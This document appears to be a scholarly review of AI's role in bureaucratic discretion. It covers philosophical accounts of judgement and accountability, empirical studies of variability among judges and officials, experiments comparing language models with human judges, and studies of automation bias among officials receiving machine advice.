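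*Machine Intelligence, Bureaucracy, and Human Control*, a 2022 article by Bullock, Huang and Kim, also uses the account of organisations behind this argument. The account emphasises specialised jobs and authority that passes down a hierarchy, with managers coordinating the two. Kim cites the article in his 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Technology, Innovation, and Government*, and argues that AI differs from earlier technology because it can make decisions autonomously. In a companion chapter, *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations* (2022), Bullock, Huang and colleagues accordingly list loss of managerial control among the main challenges for agencies that use AI.

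Kim's argument shows that instructions have gaps and that something fills them, but not that whatever fills them exercises judgement. If an office tossed a coin whenever its manual didn't cover a case, the coin would settle the case, but nobody would say the coin had discretion. The rule-based program is not much closer to judgement, since it stops or applies a designer's default when the event date is missing. A language model told to decide whether the claimant has good cause is a harder case. Its output depends on her reasons and on the legal standard, as a caseworker's decision would, and can be wrong by that standard. In Dworkin's terms, the task calls for weak discretion. Some people would say the model exercises judgement because its output responds to reasons, while others would insist that judgement requires understanding. Kim's argument is compatible with both views.

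The opposing view is that machines only execute choices that people have made. *Beyond Personhood* (2024), a critique of ethical analysis that treats AI as human-like, presents AI development as the coordination of a collective whose goals and politics often conflict. The opposing view describes the date program almost perfectly. It is less accurate for the score, because nobody chose the 0.9, and for the language model, because neither its developers nor the agency's managers considered this claimant's letter. However, people chose to use the model for this work, and they can be held responsible for its results even if they did not foresee each one.

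Buyl and colleagues propose a way to measure how well human choices carry over into a model. In their scheme, annotators need discretion when principles conflict over which of two answers is better, or when no principle favours either. If the principles agree, annotators have nothing to decide. In the case of the late report, "accept honest excuses" and "recover overpayments" might conflict over the penalty, while neither affects how the letter should greet her.

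Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles and two widely used collections of human preferences between pairs of answers, and used the language model GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. Where they agreed, the human annotators still preferred the other answer in 28.9% of cases in one collection and 14.4% in the other. Commercial models also ranked the principles differently from the annotators. These results count against the view that a model simply executes human choices, since the choices were inconsistent and the models did not fully reproduce the annotators' priorities. But the annotators had not worked from those 21 principles, so some of their apparently arbitrary choices may have followed a different principle, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs.

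### Neither a tool nor a moral subject

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) approach the question through responsibility in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They take from the philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea that a tool has a definite purpose and gets its meaning when a person applies it to a problem. The date program fits this description, but an AI agent that handles the whole claim fits it badly, especially since its operators cannot fully understand how it works.

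Schmitz and Bryson also refuse to treat AI as a moral subject. An agency can hold an official to account because she cares about her job, her rank and her liberty. Developers can make a program respond to penalties, but they can just as easily remove the response or delete the program's memory of the penalty. In a shorter version of the paper, they add that a digital system may not keep the same identity over time. If officials still treat the software as the responsible party, they create what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", in which nobody is responsible but the software makes it look as though somebody is.

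They therefore class AI, like hierarchy and written procedure, as a part of the institution that extends what officials can do but bears no responsibility itself. Their framework has three rules. An agency must keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. People must be able to verify the system's outputs. And the agency should introduce AI only where this weakens neither its faithful implementation of legislation nor the long-term stability that a civil service provides. Under the first rule, the accountable people need real room to decide, because otherwise they would only take the blame for decisions they did not control.

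The second rule is the hardest to follow. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials need not understand a system's inner workings if they can compare its input with its output, as when software highlights the disputed points in two documents. A caseworker can check a summary of the claimant's letter this way, but she cannot check a score of 11% by reading one file, because she would have to compare many scores with later findings to see whether they were accurate. To check a model's conclusion that the claimant had good cause, she has to decide the question herself, which takes the time the model was supposed to save.

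The framework gives good reasons to keep responsibility with people, but it doesn't refute Kim, because a model could have something like discretion and still be unfit to answer for how it used that discretion.

### Indifferent and identical officials

Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, objects that moral discussions of AI in government often treat it as a neutral instrument or as the counterpart of a policy-maker. She thinks it is often better compared to an indifferent street-level bureaucrat. This type comes from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, whose *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) describes how frontline staff can take on a narrow role as indifferent officials, caregivers or enforcers. An indifferent official may process the late report correctly without being affected by anything in the letter.

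Vredenburgh also warns of uniformity. In an office of forty caseworkers, a few may always telephone the employer, some may suspect everybody, and one may question the manager's instruction about countersigning excuses. Zacka values this mixture because staff with different dispositions correct and complement one another. If one program replaces all forty, every claimant meets the same disposition. Schmitz and Bryson share the concern but object to picturing identical artificial officials, because software does not come in units that replace people one for one. They fear a worse outcome, an agency with too few staff to absorb a crisis or resist an extreme government.

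In a separate review article, *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that officials should have more room for their own purposes than the political theorist Chiara Cordelli allows. But with such room, the result for two claimants with the same excuse depends on which official handles each case. A mixture of dispositions among officials may well protect the institution while treating individual claimants unequally. Bell counts inconsistent decisions by low-level officials among the endemic problems that AI might reduce. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai start from the well-documented errors and biases of human administration, and advise agencies to ask whether a tool would do better than the present arrangement.

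"Indifferent" describes the date program and the score well, but it fits a language model less clearly, because the model's draft can change with the tone of the letter. The worry about uniformity may apply even more strongly to language models, because many agencies can buy the same model.

### Deciding a case on its own merits

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines individual justice, the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this idea, because a predictive score generalises from other people's files. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, makes a similar objection to scores in criminal justice, which she thinks infringe the right to be treated as an individual. In her view, making the scores fairer or more accurate would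 not remove the objection.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that heavy reliance on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. In the late-report case, the question would change from what the claimant knew to what hourly workers tend to do. Anastasopoulos raises the more practical concern that tools based on statistical regularities can mishandle atypical cases.

However, officials generalise too. As Lipsky's account of routines would predict, a caseworker who has heard the employer excuse two hundred times is unlikely to consider it afresh. Binns's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about what people can do than about what they usually do. Language models also complicate the argument, because they process the particulars of this letter, although with patterns learned from other people's writing. The model fails if individual justice depends on how the decision is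 reached, but if it depends on whether the decision takes account of everything relevant in the case, a model might sometimes do better than a caseworker with 24 minutes.

Binns discusses two problems with his ideal of individual justice. It has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and agencies may distribute human judgement unevenly. In the threshold example, an investigator looks at the 650 flagged people, and nobody looks at the rest. Where software refuses applications and staff consider only appeals, people who do not know how to appeal get no human judgement. Solove and Matsumi add that people often review an algorithm's output badly, so a human reviewer may not provide the individual justice Binns has in mind.

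### Weber and Zacka on feeling

Weber would have seen little wrong with an official who is unmoved by the letter. He thought a bureaucracy came closer to perfection the more completely it excluded "love, hatred" and other personal feelings that nobody can predict. His ideal official carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions", in the wording Schmitz and Bryson quote. The Dutch department head who turned against a student for arriving by car showed the kind of feeling Weber wanted to keep out.

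*What's old is new*, a chapter on AI and bureaucracy, extends this line of thought, arguing that AI perfects bureaucracy by dehumanising it further. It expresses strong scepticism that regulation can bring AI under meaningful human control. Schmitz and Bryson also regard AI as a continuation of Weber's bureaucracy but conclude that careful design could make agencies more accountable, so the continuity alone doesn't show which view is right.

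Zacka defends feeling because it helps officials notice what matters in a case. Suppose the claimant hesitates when the caseworker mentions the reporting form. The caseworker feels uneasy, asks the claimant whether she has read it, and learns that her daughter reads the agency's letters to her. A linguistic limitation already counts towards good cause under the staff instructions for the related earnings reports, so the caseworker needs no new rule once the claimant's difficulty is known.

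Weber objected to feeling as a reason for a decision, but here it helps an official find the facts. She can respect both views up to a point if she lets her unease prompt the question and then bases her decision on the answer. However, sympathy also affects whom she asks. She may feel uneasy about a woman who resembles her mother but not about a surly young man who reads just as badly. A language model might pick out the phrase "my daughter is writing this for me" without feeling anything, so feeling may be only one way of noticing. But the model will have no information about a hesitation at the counter unless somebody records it.

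### Which of these claims could be tested

Zacka's claim is fairly easy to test. Researchers could put a relevant detail, such as the daughter who reads the letters, in half of a set of files and count how often caseworkers and models mention it. They could add a sad but legally irrelevant detail to other files and see whether it changes the decision. If feeling only helps officials notice what matters, only the relevant detail should affect their decisions.

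Researchers could test Vredenburgh's warning about uniformity by giving the same hundred files to forty caseworkers and to several models, then comparing how much the decisions vary. If the models agreed with one another far more often than the caseworkers did, she would be right about the uniformity, but whether it is bad would remain a moral question.

To test Kim's claim, researchers could make a model's instructions more and more detailed and record how much its decisions still depend on things the instructions do not mention. This would measure how much the rules leave open, but it would not persuade anyone who thinks that judgement requires understanding. Researchers could test the opposing view in a similar way, by changing one human choice at a time, such as the threshold or the wording of an instruction, and counting how many decisions change.

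An agency could test Schmitz and Bryson's second rule by inserting known errors into a system's outputs and counting how many its staff catch. Their refusal to treat AI as a moral subject is harder to test, because it depends on what accountability requires. The same is true of Binns's claim that only people can provide individual justice. Testing his worry about uneven human judgement would require only good records. An agency could compare the income, education and first language of claimants whose cases a person considered with those of claimants whose cases nobody did.

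## Case records and tests comparing officials with machines

To find out how far a decision depends on the person making it, researchers would ideally give the same file to many officials and compare the results. Agencies hardly ever allow this with live cases, but some courts come close by assigning cases to judges at random. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* compares this to a drug trial in which asylum seekers receive different judges instead of different drugs. (TRAC is a nonprofit project that analyses United States government records.) Once each judge has heard enough cases, all of them will have received about the same mix of strong and weak claims. If two judges in the same court still grant asylum at very different rates, the strength of the claims cannot explain the difference.

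When one judge grants 20% of claims and her colleague grants 60% of an equivalent set, at least one of them is probably making many mistakes, but the grant rates alone don't show which.

### Asylum grant rates

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed decisions from every level of the American asylum system, including 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Half of the Miami judges deviated from the court's average grant rate for Colombians by more than 50%. If the average had been 40%, for example, those judges would have granted fewer than 20% or more than 60% of the claims.

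The chance of winning also varied with the judge's gender and previous career, and with whether the applicant had a good lawyer. The result for lawyers is harder to interpret because applicants don't get lawyers at random, and good lawyers may choose stronger cases.

TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), which covers six years of decisions up to August 2025, shows that the gaps have not closed. In San Francisco, the most generous judge granted 97.1% of claims and the least generous 4.8%. In New York, the rates were 92.4% and 2.6%. These figures compare only the two most extreme judges in each large court. Part of the gap may also come from differences in caseload, because some judges hear mainly detained applicants and the figures, unlike those for Miami, do not hold applicants' nationality constant.

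More recent figures show how much a judge's superiors can affect decisions. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted asylum in 5.5% of the cases they decided in June 2026, down from 38.2% in August 2024. Immigration judges work for the Department of Justice, which can dismiss them, and 279 were fired or resigned within two financial years. New appointments do not account for the whole change. Of 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters refused a larger share at the end than at the beginning, by an average of 33 percentage points. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Immigration Judges Pushed to Deny Asylum in New Training* (2026) summarises a press report that top officials told new judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances. Judges also had to hear four to six cases a day, up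 from about three.

The decline began before the change of administration, and the mix of applicants may have changed too, so we can't attribute all of it to instructions. A court in which every judge refuses nearly everyone is very consistent, but we can't tell from that whether its decisions are right.

### Football defeats and meal breaks

Grant rates show that judges differ from one another. To find out whether one judge's decisions change with her mood, researchers need an event that affects the judge but is unrelated to the cases. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) compared juvenile court sentences in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. Judges imposed longer sentences in the week after the team lost a game it was expected to win. Unexpected wins made no difference, and neither did losses in games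 expected to be close.

An emotional explanation is more plausible because the effect came from judges who had taken their first degree at that university, and because it depended on whether the defeat was a surprise. The increase in sentence length fell mainly on Black defendants, which suggests that a bad mood can strengthen prejudice as well as make a judge harsher in general. But the study covers only one team in one state, and its findings about particular groups of judges and defendants rest on smaller samples than the main result.

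Psyche's *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* mentions both food breaks and unexpected sports results, but the evidence on breaks is weaker. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour in about 65% of cases. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the judges had eaten. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges tire after many decisions in a row and then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

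That explanation is less convincing if the order of the cases was not random, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) argued in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often at any time of day, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for these factors.

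*The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to show that sensible scheduling could produce much of the fall in favourable rulings, even if the judge was not tired at all. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge with five minutes left before lunch may put off a file that looks long and take a short one, which is more likely to end in refusal. Fatigue may still have contributed, but we cannot tell from the parole data by how much.

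Studies of successive rulings suggest that judges are sometimes less likely to grant a claim just because they granted the last one, an instance of the gambler's fallacy.

### Consistency, accuracy and unusual facts

The gambler's fallacy is one of many weaknesses in human judgement that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, collect in a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts. They also offer a notation for comparing judges with programs. Let Y be what happens after the decision, such as whether a released defendant returns for trial. A program predicts Y from the recorded facts X, such as age and earlier convictions:

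Ŷ_M = f(X)

A judge's prediction depends on more:

Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε)

U stands for relevant facts that nobody recorded for the program, and ε for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. The functions f and g describe how the program and the judge, respectively, turn their inputs into a prediction.

A decision-maker is consistent if it reaches the same result whenever the relevant facts are the same, so that ε makes no difference. It is accurate if its predictions are close to Y. It attends to unusual facts if U changes its decision when it should. A program with a fixed formula is always consistent, but it has no access to U and may or may not be accurate.

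Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for all three ingredients of the judge's formula in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates chose whether to recommend release on a personal bond or to require a cash bond. For each magistrate, the researchers fitted small decision trees, short chains of yes/no questions about matters such as the defendant's age and pending charges. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the trees reproduced at least 85% of decisions.

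That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases and a program that always predicted refusal would have been right that often. Manchanda and colleagues had also set aside the decisions that none of the good trees could explain, which makes the remaining ones look more regular.

Individual magistrates reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. A defendant's age may therefore help him before one magistrate and hurt him before another, even though each magistrate follows a fairly regular pattern.

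Decisions that no decision tree could explain made up between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions. Every one involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. This is good evidence that magistrates have information the database lacks and that they talk about it. It is weaker evidence that they use it well, since a magistrate can mention a detail that did not decide the case, or give it too much weight.

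Judges often use fewer facts than they claim to. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which a rule with only two factors best accounted for the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. American federal courts consider up to thirteen factors when deciding whether two trademarks might confuse customers, but only two appear to affect the result.

### Bail decisions and the people nobody released

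In a 2018 study, Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City judges with a program that predicted what defendants would do before trial. The program used gradient boosted trees, a method that adds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It produced a predictive score of the kind described in the last section, and it long predates the idea of asking a language model to decide a case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why the study is still important.

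Its main problem was missing outcomes. Researchers can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge released him, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Assuming that a jailed man would have behaved like a released man of the same age with the same record can make the judge look worse than she was. The assumption is wrong, for example, if she jailed him because he had announced in the courtroom that he was leaving town.

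Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with much of this by using the random assignment of defendants to judges. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 91 fail to appear. The program then picks the 200 people it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 900 and treats them as jailed. If 70 of those 200 failed to appear, the remaining 700 include 65 failures, which is 26 fewer than the strict judge had with the same number of releases. The researchers have a real outcome for every person the program considered, because the lenient judge released them all.

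This comparison works only for decisions to jail more people than the lenient judge did. For defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate possible outcomes using different assumptions about facts missing from the records.

They also chose bail because the law limited judges to predicting how a defendant would behave before trial. At sentencing, a judge also considers punishment and deterrence, so a decision that looks like a poor forecast may have had another purpose. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted-payoff problem.

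In the simulations, using the program could reduce failures to appear and other misconduct by up to 24.7%. Coglianese and Lai, who use the study to argue for automation, specify that this was with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, using the program could cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without any increase in misconduct, while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They were too lenient with dangerous defendants who faced a minor charge and too severe with safe ones who faced a serious charge. Strict judges jailed additional defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next riskiest.

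A second program, trained to imitate the judges rather than to predict misconduct, also did better than the judges. It reproduced their usual weighting of the recorded facts but left out their departures from it. On average, then, those departures seem to have made the judges' predictions worse. This weakens the argument that officials should have discretion because they notice what the file leaves out. They may still notice useful things in some cases, since good and bad departures can occur in the same set of decisions.

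Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Letting a program decide the cases where they made such mistakes gave better results, but whether it should replace judges in every case depended on how one weighed jailing people against the harm they might do if released.

The result also depends on the program. The Public Safety Assessment is an American risk score that adds up points for nine factors. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that its recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working without it, and were unnecessarily harsh. A common measure of such tools is the probability that they score a person who goes on to fail higher than one who does not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. An earlier review found values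 between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, which are useful but far from perfect. Even a tool that beats judges on paper may change little when judges can ignore its advice.

### A sympathetic defendant and a weak precedent

Researchers can count the outcomes of bail decisions. When judges decide what the law requires, no later event can be compared with their answer, so experimenters change one detail of a case and see whether the decision changes.

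In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They separately varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether a weak precedent supported the decision under appeal. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide one of the four versions. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

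Anyone reviewing the decisions could therefore read all of the judges' written explanations carefully and still not discover what had influenced them.

Only 32 judges took part in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, however, so about 16 read about each defendant. A sample that small can detect only large effects, and may exaggerate the ones it finds. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a different case, a dispute over a car accident. They again found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decision, but no evidence that sympathy did. The claim that judges follow their sympathies is therefore much less secure than the 2016 result alone suggests.

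Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to the language model GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Law students in the same experiment had responded similarly. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner reported a similar contrast in cases about which state's law should apply. The human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner was not sure this counted in the models' favour, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people want students as judges. He suggested that models learn the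 official account of the law from published opinions, which tend to leave out what actually influenced the judge.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering about 50,000 decisions across six experiments. It compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in cases where the legal rule conflicted with fairness. People tended to balance the two, but the models mostly did not. When told to follow the law, the models ignored fairness in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when told to do justice, they ignored the rule. Asking them for reasons or supplying precedents changed little, but prompting them to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid.

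The person who writes the instruction may therefore matter more than anything in the case. If an agency used such a model, a designer who typed "apply the regulation" or "reach a fair result" would choose between law and equity for every claimant.

The models in these published experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of autumn 2026 are far more capable. More capable models might be better at judging when to make an exception to a rule, or they might only make fewer mistakes in applying it. Repeat experiments with newer models would have to test the two abilities separately.

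### Asking a language model the same question twice

Katz and Zamir's models varied much less than people did. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) similarly found that people disagreed with each other on legal tasks far more than different models did. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found a good deal of inconsistency even within a single model.

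Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested three models on 500 federal appeals in which the three judges had split two to one. Another model summarised each case, changed the names and set out the best arguments for both sides. They then put each question to each of the three models 20 times in identical words, with the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, set to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers favoured a different party from the rest.

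| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Tossing a coin would have produced about 50% agreement with the court, since there were only two possible winners. One of the three judges had also disagreed with the result, and the summaries deliberately made both sides look equally strong, so the model's agreement rate doesn't simply show that it was inaccurate. The instability is more troubling. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument, and a claimant who received one would have had no reason to suspect that another run could produce the opposite answer.

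The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the contrast with Posner's results. A model can apply a rule consistently when the rule settles the case, but small differences in the calculation can change its answer when no rule does. If this explanation is right, models are least reliable in the cases where discretion matters most.

Tests on a different task fit this explanation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeatedly judged which of two chatbot answers was better, again at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 40 of the 50 pairs. On the other ten pairs, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that models agreed with themselves about 86% of the time at a higher temperature, but that different models disagreed with each other on many items. Rating chatbot answers is very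 different from deciding a legal claim, so these percentages do not apply to legal decisions.

Researchers still disagree about whether different models would treat citizens alike. *Generative Gap Filling* found that models converged even across model families and differently worded prompts. Rizner, however, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model amounts to choosing among competing philosophies of contract, and he recommends checking important advice against several systems. An agency that relied on a single model might unknowingly adopt a legal philosophy.

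When answers are random, it may also matter who makes them. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who permanently lost his post after settling a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School reported, Posner said that if a close case came down to a coin toss, he would want a person to toss the coin, because people could then argue about the result.

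### Wording, emotion and group identity

An irrelevant detail can change a model's answer even when repeated runs agree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that models tended to prefer whichever answer came first, and that rewording the instruction changed the verdicts. Taking the majority answer from many runs of the same prompt does not remove this kind of bias, because most of the runs share it.

The evidence on emotion is less uniform than Posner and Saran's experiment suggests. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested language models as jurors in controversial criminal cases, giving each simulated juror a personal profile and varying the defendant's background and emotional statement. The statements could help or harm the defendant. Early impressions tended to persist, and the simulated jurors' decisions depended partly on their ideology or their affinity with the defendant.

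These results need not contradict the finding that GPT-4o ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran asked the model to act as a judge, whereas the model in this experiment played a character with opinions of its own. The different instructions may explain the different behaviour, although the cases and models also differed. A written statement also could not convey tears or a trembling voice, which may affect real jurors more than the words.

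*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closer to the work of a benefits office. In earlier research, sadness unrelated to the case made people recommend more public assistance, while anger made them recommend less. The gap narrowed when they had other things to think about. *Sparks of Rationality* adapted this test for language models, using short, neutral descriptions of people facing eviction, job loss or medical bills, and steering the models towards an emotion before they answered. The results for anger were hard to interpret, because a model steered towards "anger" may have ended up closer to moral outrage or compassion. We should therefore be careful about equating a model's labelled state with the same emotion in a caseworker.

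Researchers test whether group identity affects a decision by changing only that detail in the case file. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) sets out 65 labels for such tests in criminal cases, based partly on Chinese court documents. They include characteristics of the defendant and the victim, the time of the crime, and whether the trial is broadcast online. A test limited to race and gender would not detect a model that gave harsher sentences when trials were broadcast.

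Tests that change one detail of a case file, such as the defendant's ethnicity, are easier to run on models than on people. A judge who receives both versions will notice, so researchers have to compare many different judges. They can give a model a thousand versions in an afternoon. An agency could therefore learn much more about bias in its software than in its staff, if it ran the tests and looked at the results.

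### From courtrooms to other public offices

Much of the evidence on variation also covers officials other than judges. *Refugee Roulette* included 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, administrative staff who interview applicants outside court. In one regional office, 60% of the officers had grant rates for Chinese applicants that deviated by more than 50% from the office's average. Some officers granted none of these claims, and others granted up to 68%. Researchers later obtained 383,000 cases from the same service for the book *Lives in the Balance*, according to Temple Law School's *Ramji-Nogales Publishes Asylum Adjudication Study*.

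Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, recognised a familiar pattern in the asylum findings, since similar disparities had already appeared elsewhere in agency decision-making. Coglianese and Lai cite the processing of disability benefits, where results differ markedly from one official to another. Large differences are likely wherever one official assesses a person's story under a loose standard, because officials have much more room to disagree there than clerks do when comparing two dates.

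The evidence on accuracy covers fewer kinds of decision. Bail attracted researchers because they can check whether a defendant returned to court. If a caseworker excuses a woman for reporting her job late, no later event will show whether she really thought her employer would tell the agency. A program could learn to predict which excuses caseworkers accept, but those predictions could not show that it judges excuses more accurately than caseworkers do.

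Experiments with prepared files also leave out a large part of frontline work. A judge normally hears two opposing sides, and the models in these tests received summaries in which somebody had already decided what was relevant. A caseworker has to find the facts herself, by asking why someone hesitated at the counter or telephoning an employer. We also learn little from one-off cases about teachers or social workers who deal with the same family for years, or about ministers, who choose policies instead of deciding claims. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which tested language models on immigration decisions, described their biases in public administration as under-explored. To compare models with caseworkers fairly, researchers would have to include the stage before the file exists, when someone decides which questions to ask.

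## Experiments in which officials receive machine advice

Agencies often use machines for advice and leave the decision to a person, so comparing officials with machines does not measure how well the two work together. An official may follow the machine's advice when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. To study this, researchers give people prepared cases with machine advice and randomly vary one feature of the advice.

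An experiment in which all the advice is wrong can show that officials follow it, but not whether they would do better without the software that gives it. In an invented example, 600 caseworkers check whether a claimant reported a new job on time, using a file that has one correct answer. Of the 200 who get no advice, 70% answer correctly, compared with 85% of the 200 who get correct advice and 55% of the 200 who get wrong advice. The wrong advice does harm, but the agency might still want the software. If it were right in 90% of cases, caseworkers using it would answer correctly 82% of the time. They would do worse than caseworkers without advice only if the software were wrong more than half the time.

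Researchers also vary the supposed source of the advice and whether it comes with an explanation. They mostly look for automation bias and selective adherence. Automation bias is the tendency to follow machine advice despite contrary evidence, or to stop checking because a machine is in use. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice mainly when it agrees with one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes.

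### Predictions about teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for both tendencies in three Dutch experiments. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm any more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Participants may still have followed bad advice too often, since the comparison shows only that they treated the two sources alike.

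The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result for the source of the advice. This time the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

An agency that checked only the software could miss this problem. For example, a program might flag ten minority teachers and ten majority teachers, with equal accuracy for both groups. If school managers then act on seven of the flags for minority teachers and four of those for majority teachers, the inequality comes from the managers' decisions.

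The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also showed no automation bias, but they did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. This explanation is reasonable, but the third experiment differed from the second in both its timing and the kind of participant. Civil servants might have resisted the stereotype before the scandal too, or they might have guessed what the researchers were testing. If the scandal does explain the result, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

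### Police officers and escape routes

In *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers a task similar to their own work. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime chose which of two locations to go to to help close off the area. A mock system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended a location. The recommendation either agreed or conflicted with officers' professional intuition, and came with or without an explanation. The experiment produced 294 observations.

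Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched what they already thought. Selten and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports one's existing view, and see no sign of automation bias. Officers who behave this way can catch a faulty recommendation, but a fair system will not correct their prejudices if they reject any advice that conflicts with them.

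The officers may not have been making a mistake. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the suspects fled east, and the system is right in 70% of cases. If it recommends the eastern location, she should become about 90% sure. If it recommends the western one, she should still think east more likely, at about 63%. She should change her mind only if the system is right more than 80% of the time. Preferring advice that agrees with you is therefore sensible when your own judgement is better than the machine's, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether the officers' judgement was better. To find out, an agency would need records of how both had performed on real escapes.

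The explanations set out briefly, in everyday language, why the system had recommended one location over the other. They had no detectable effect on officers' trust. With so few officers, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but another experiment on predictive policing also gives little reason to rely on explanations. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text, visual and combined explanations among retired police officers and lay users. It reports that the combined version increased the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions. None of the versions helped people to trust the system appropriately, by relying on it when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong.

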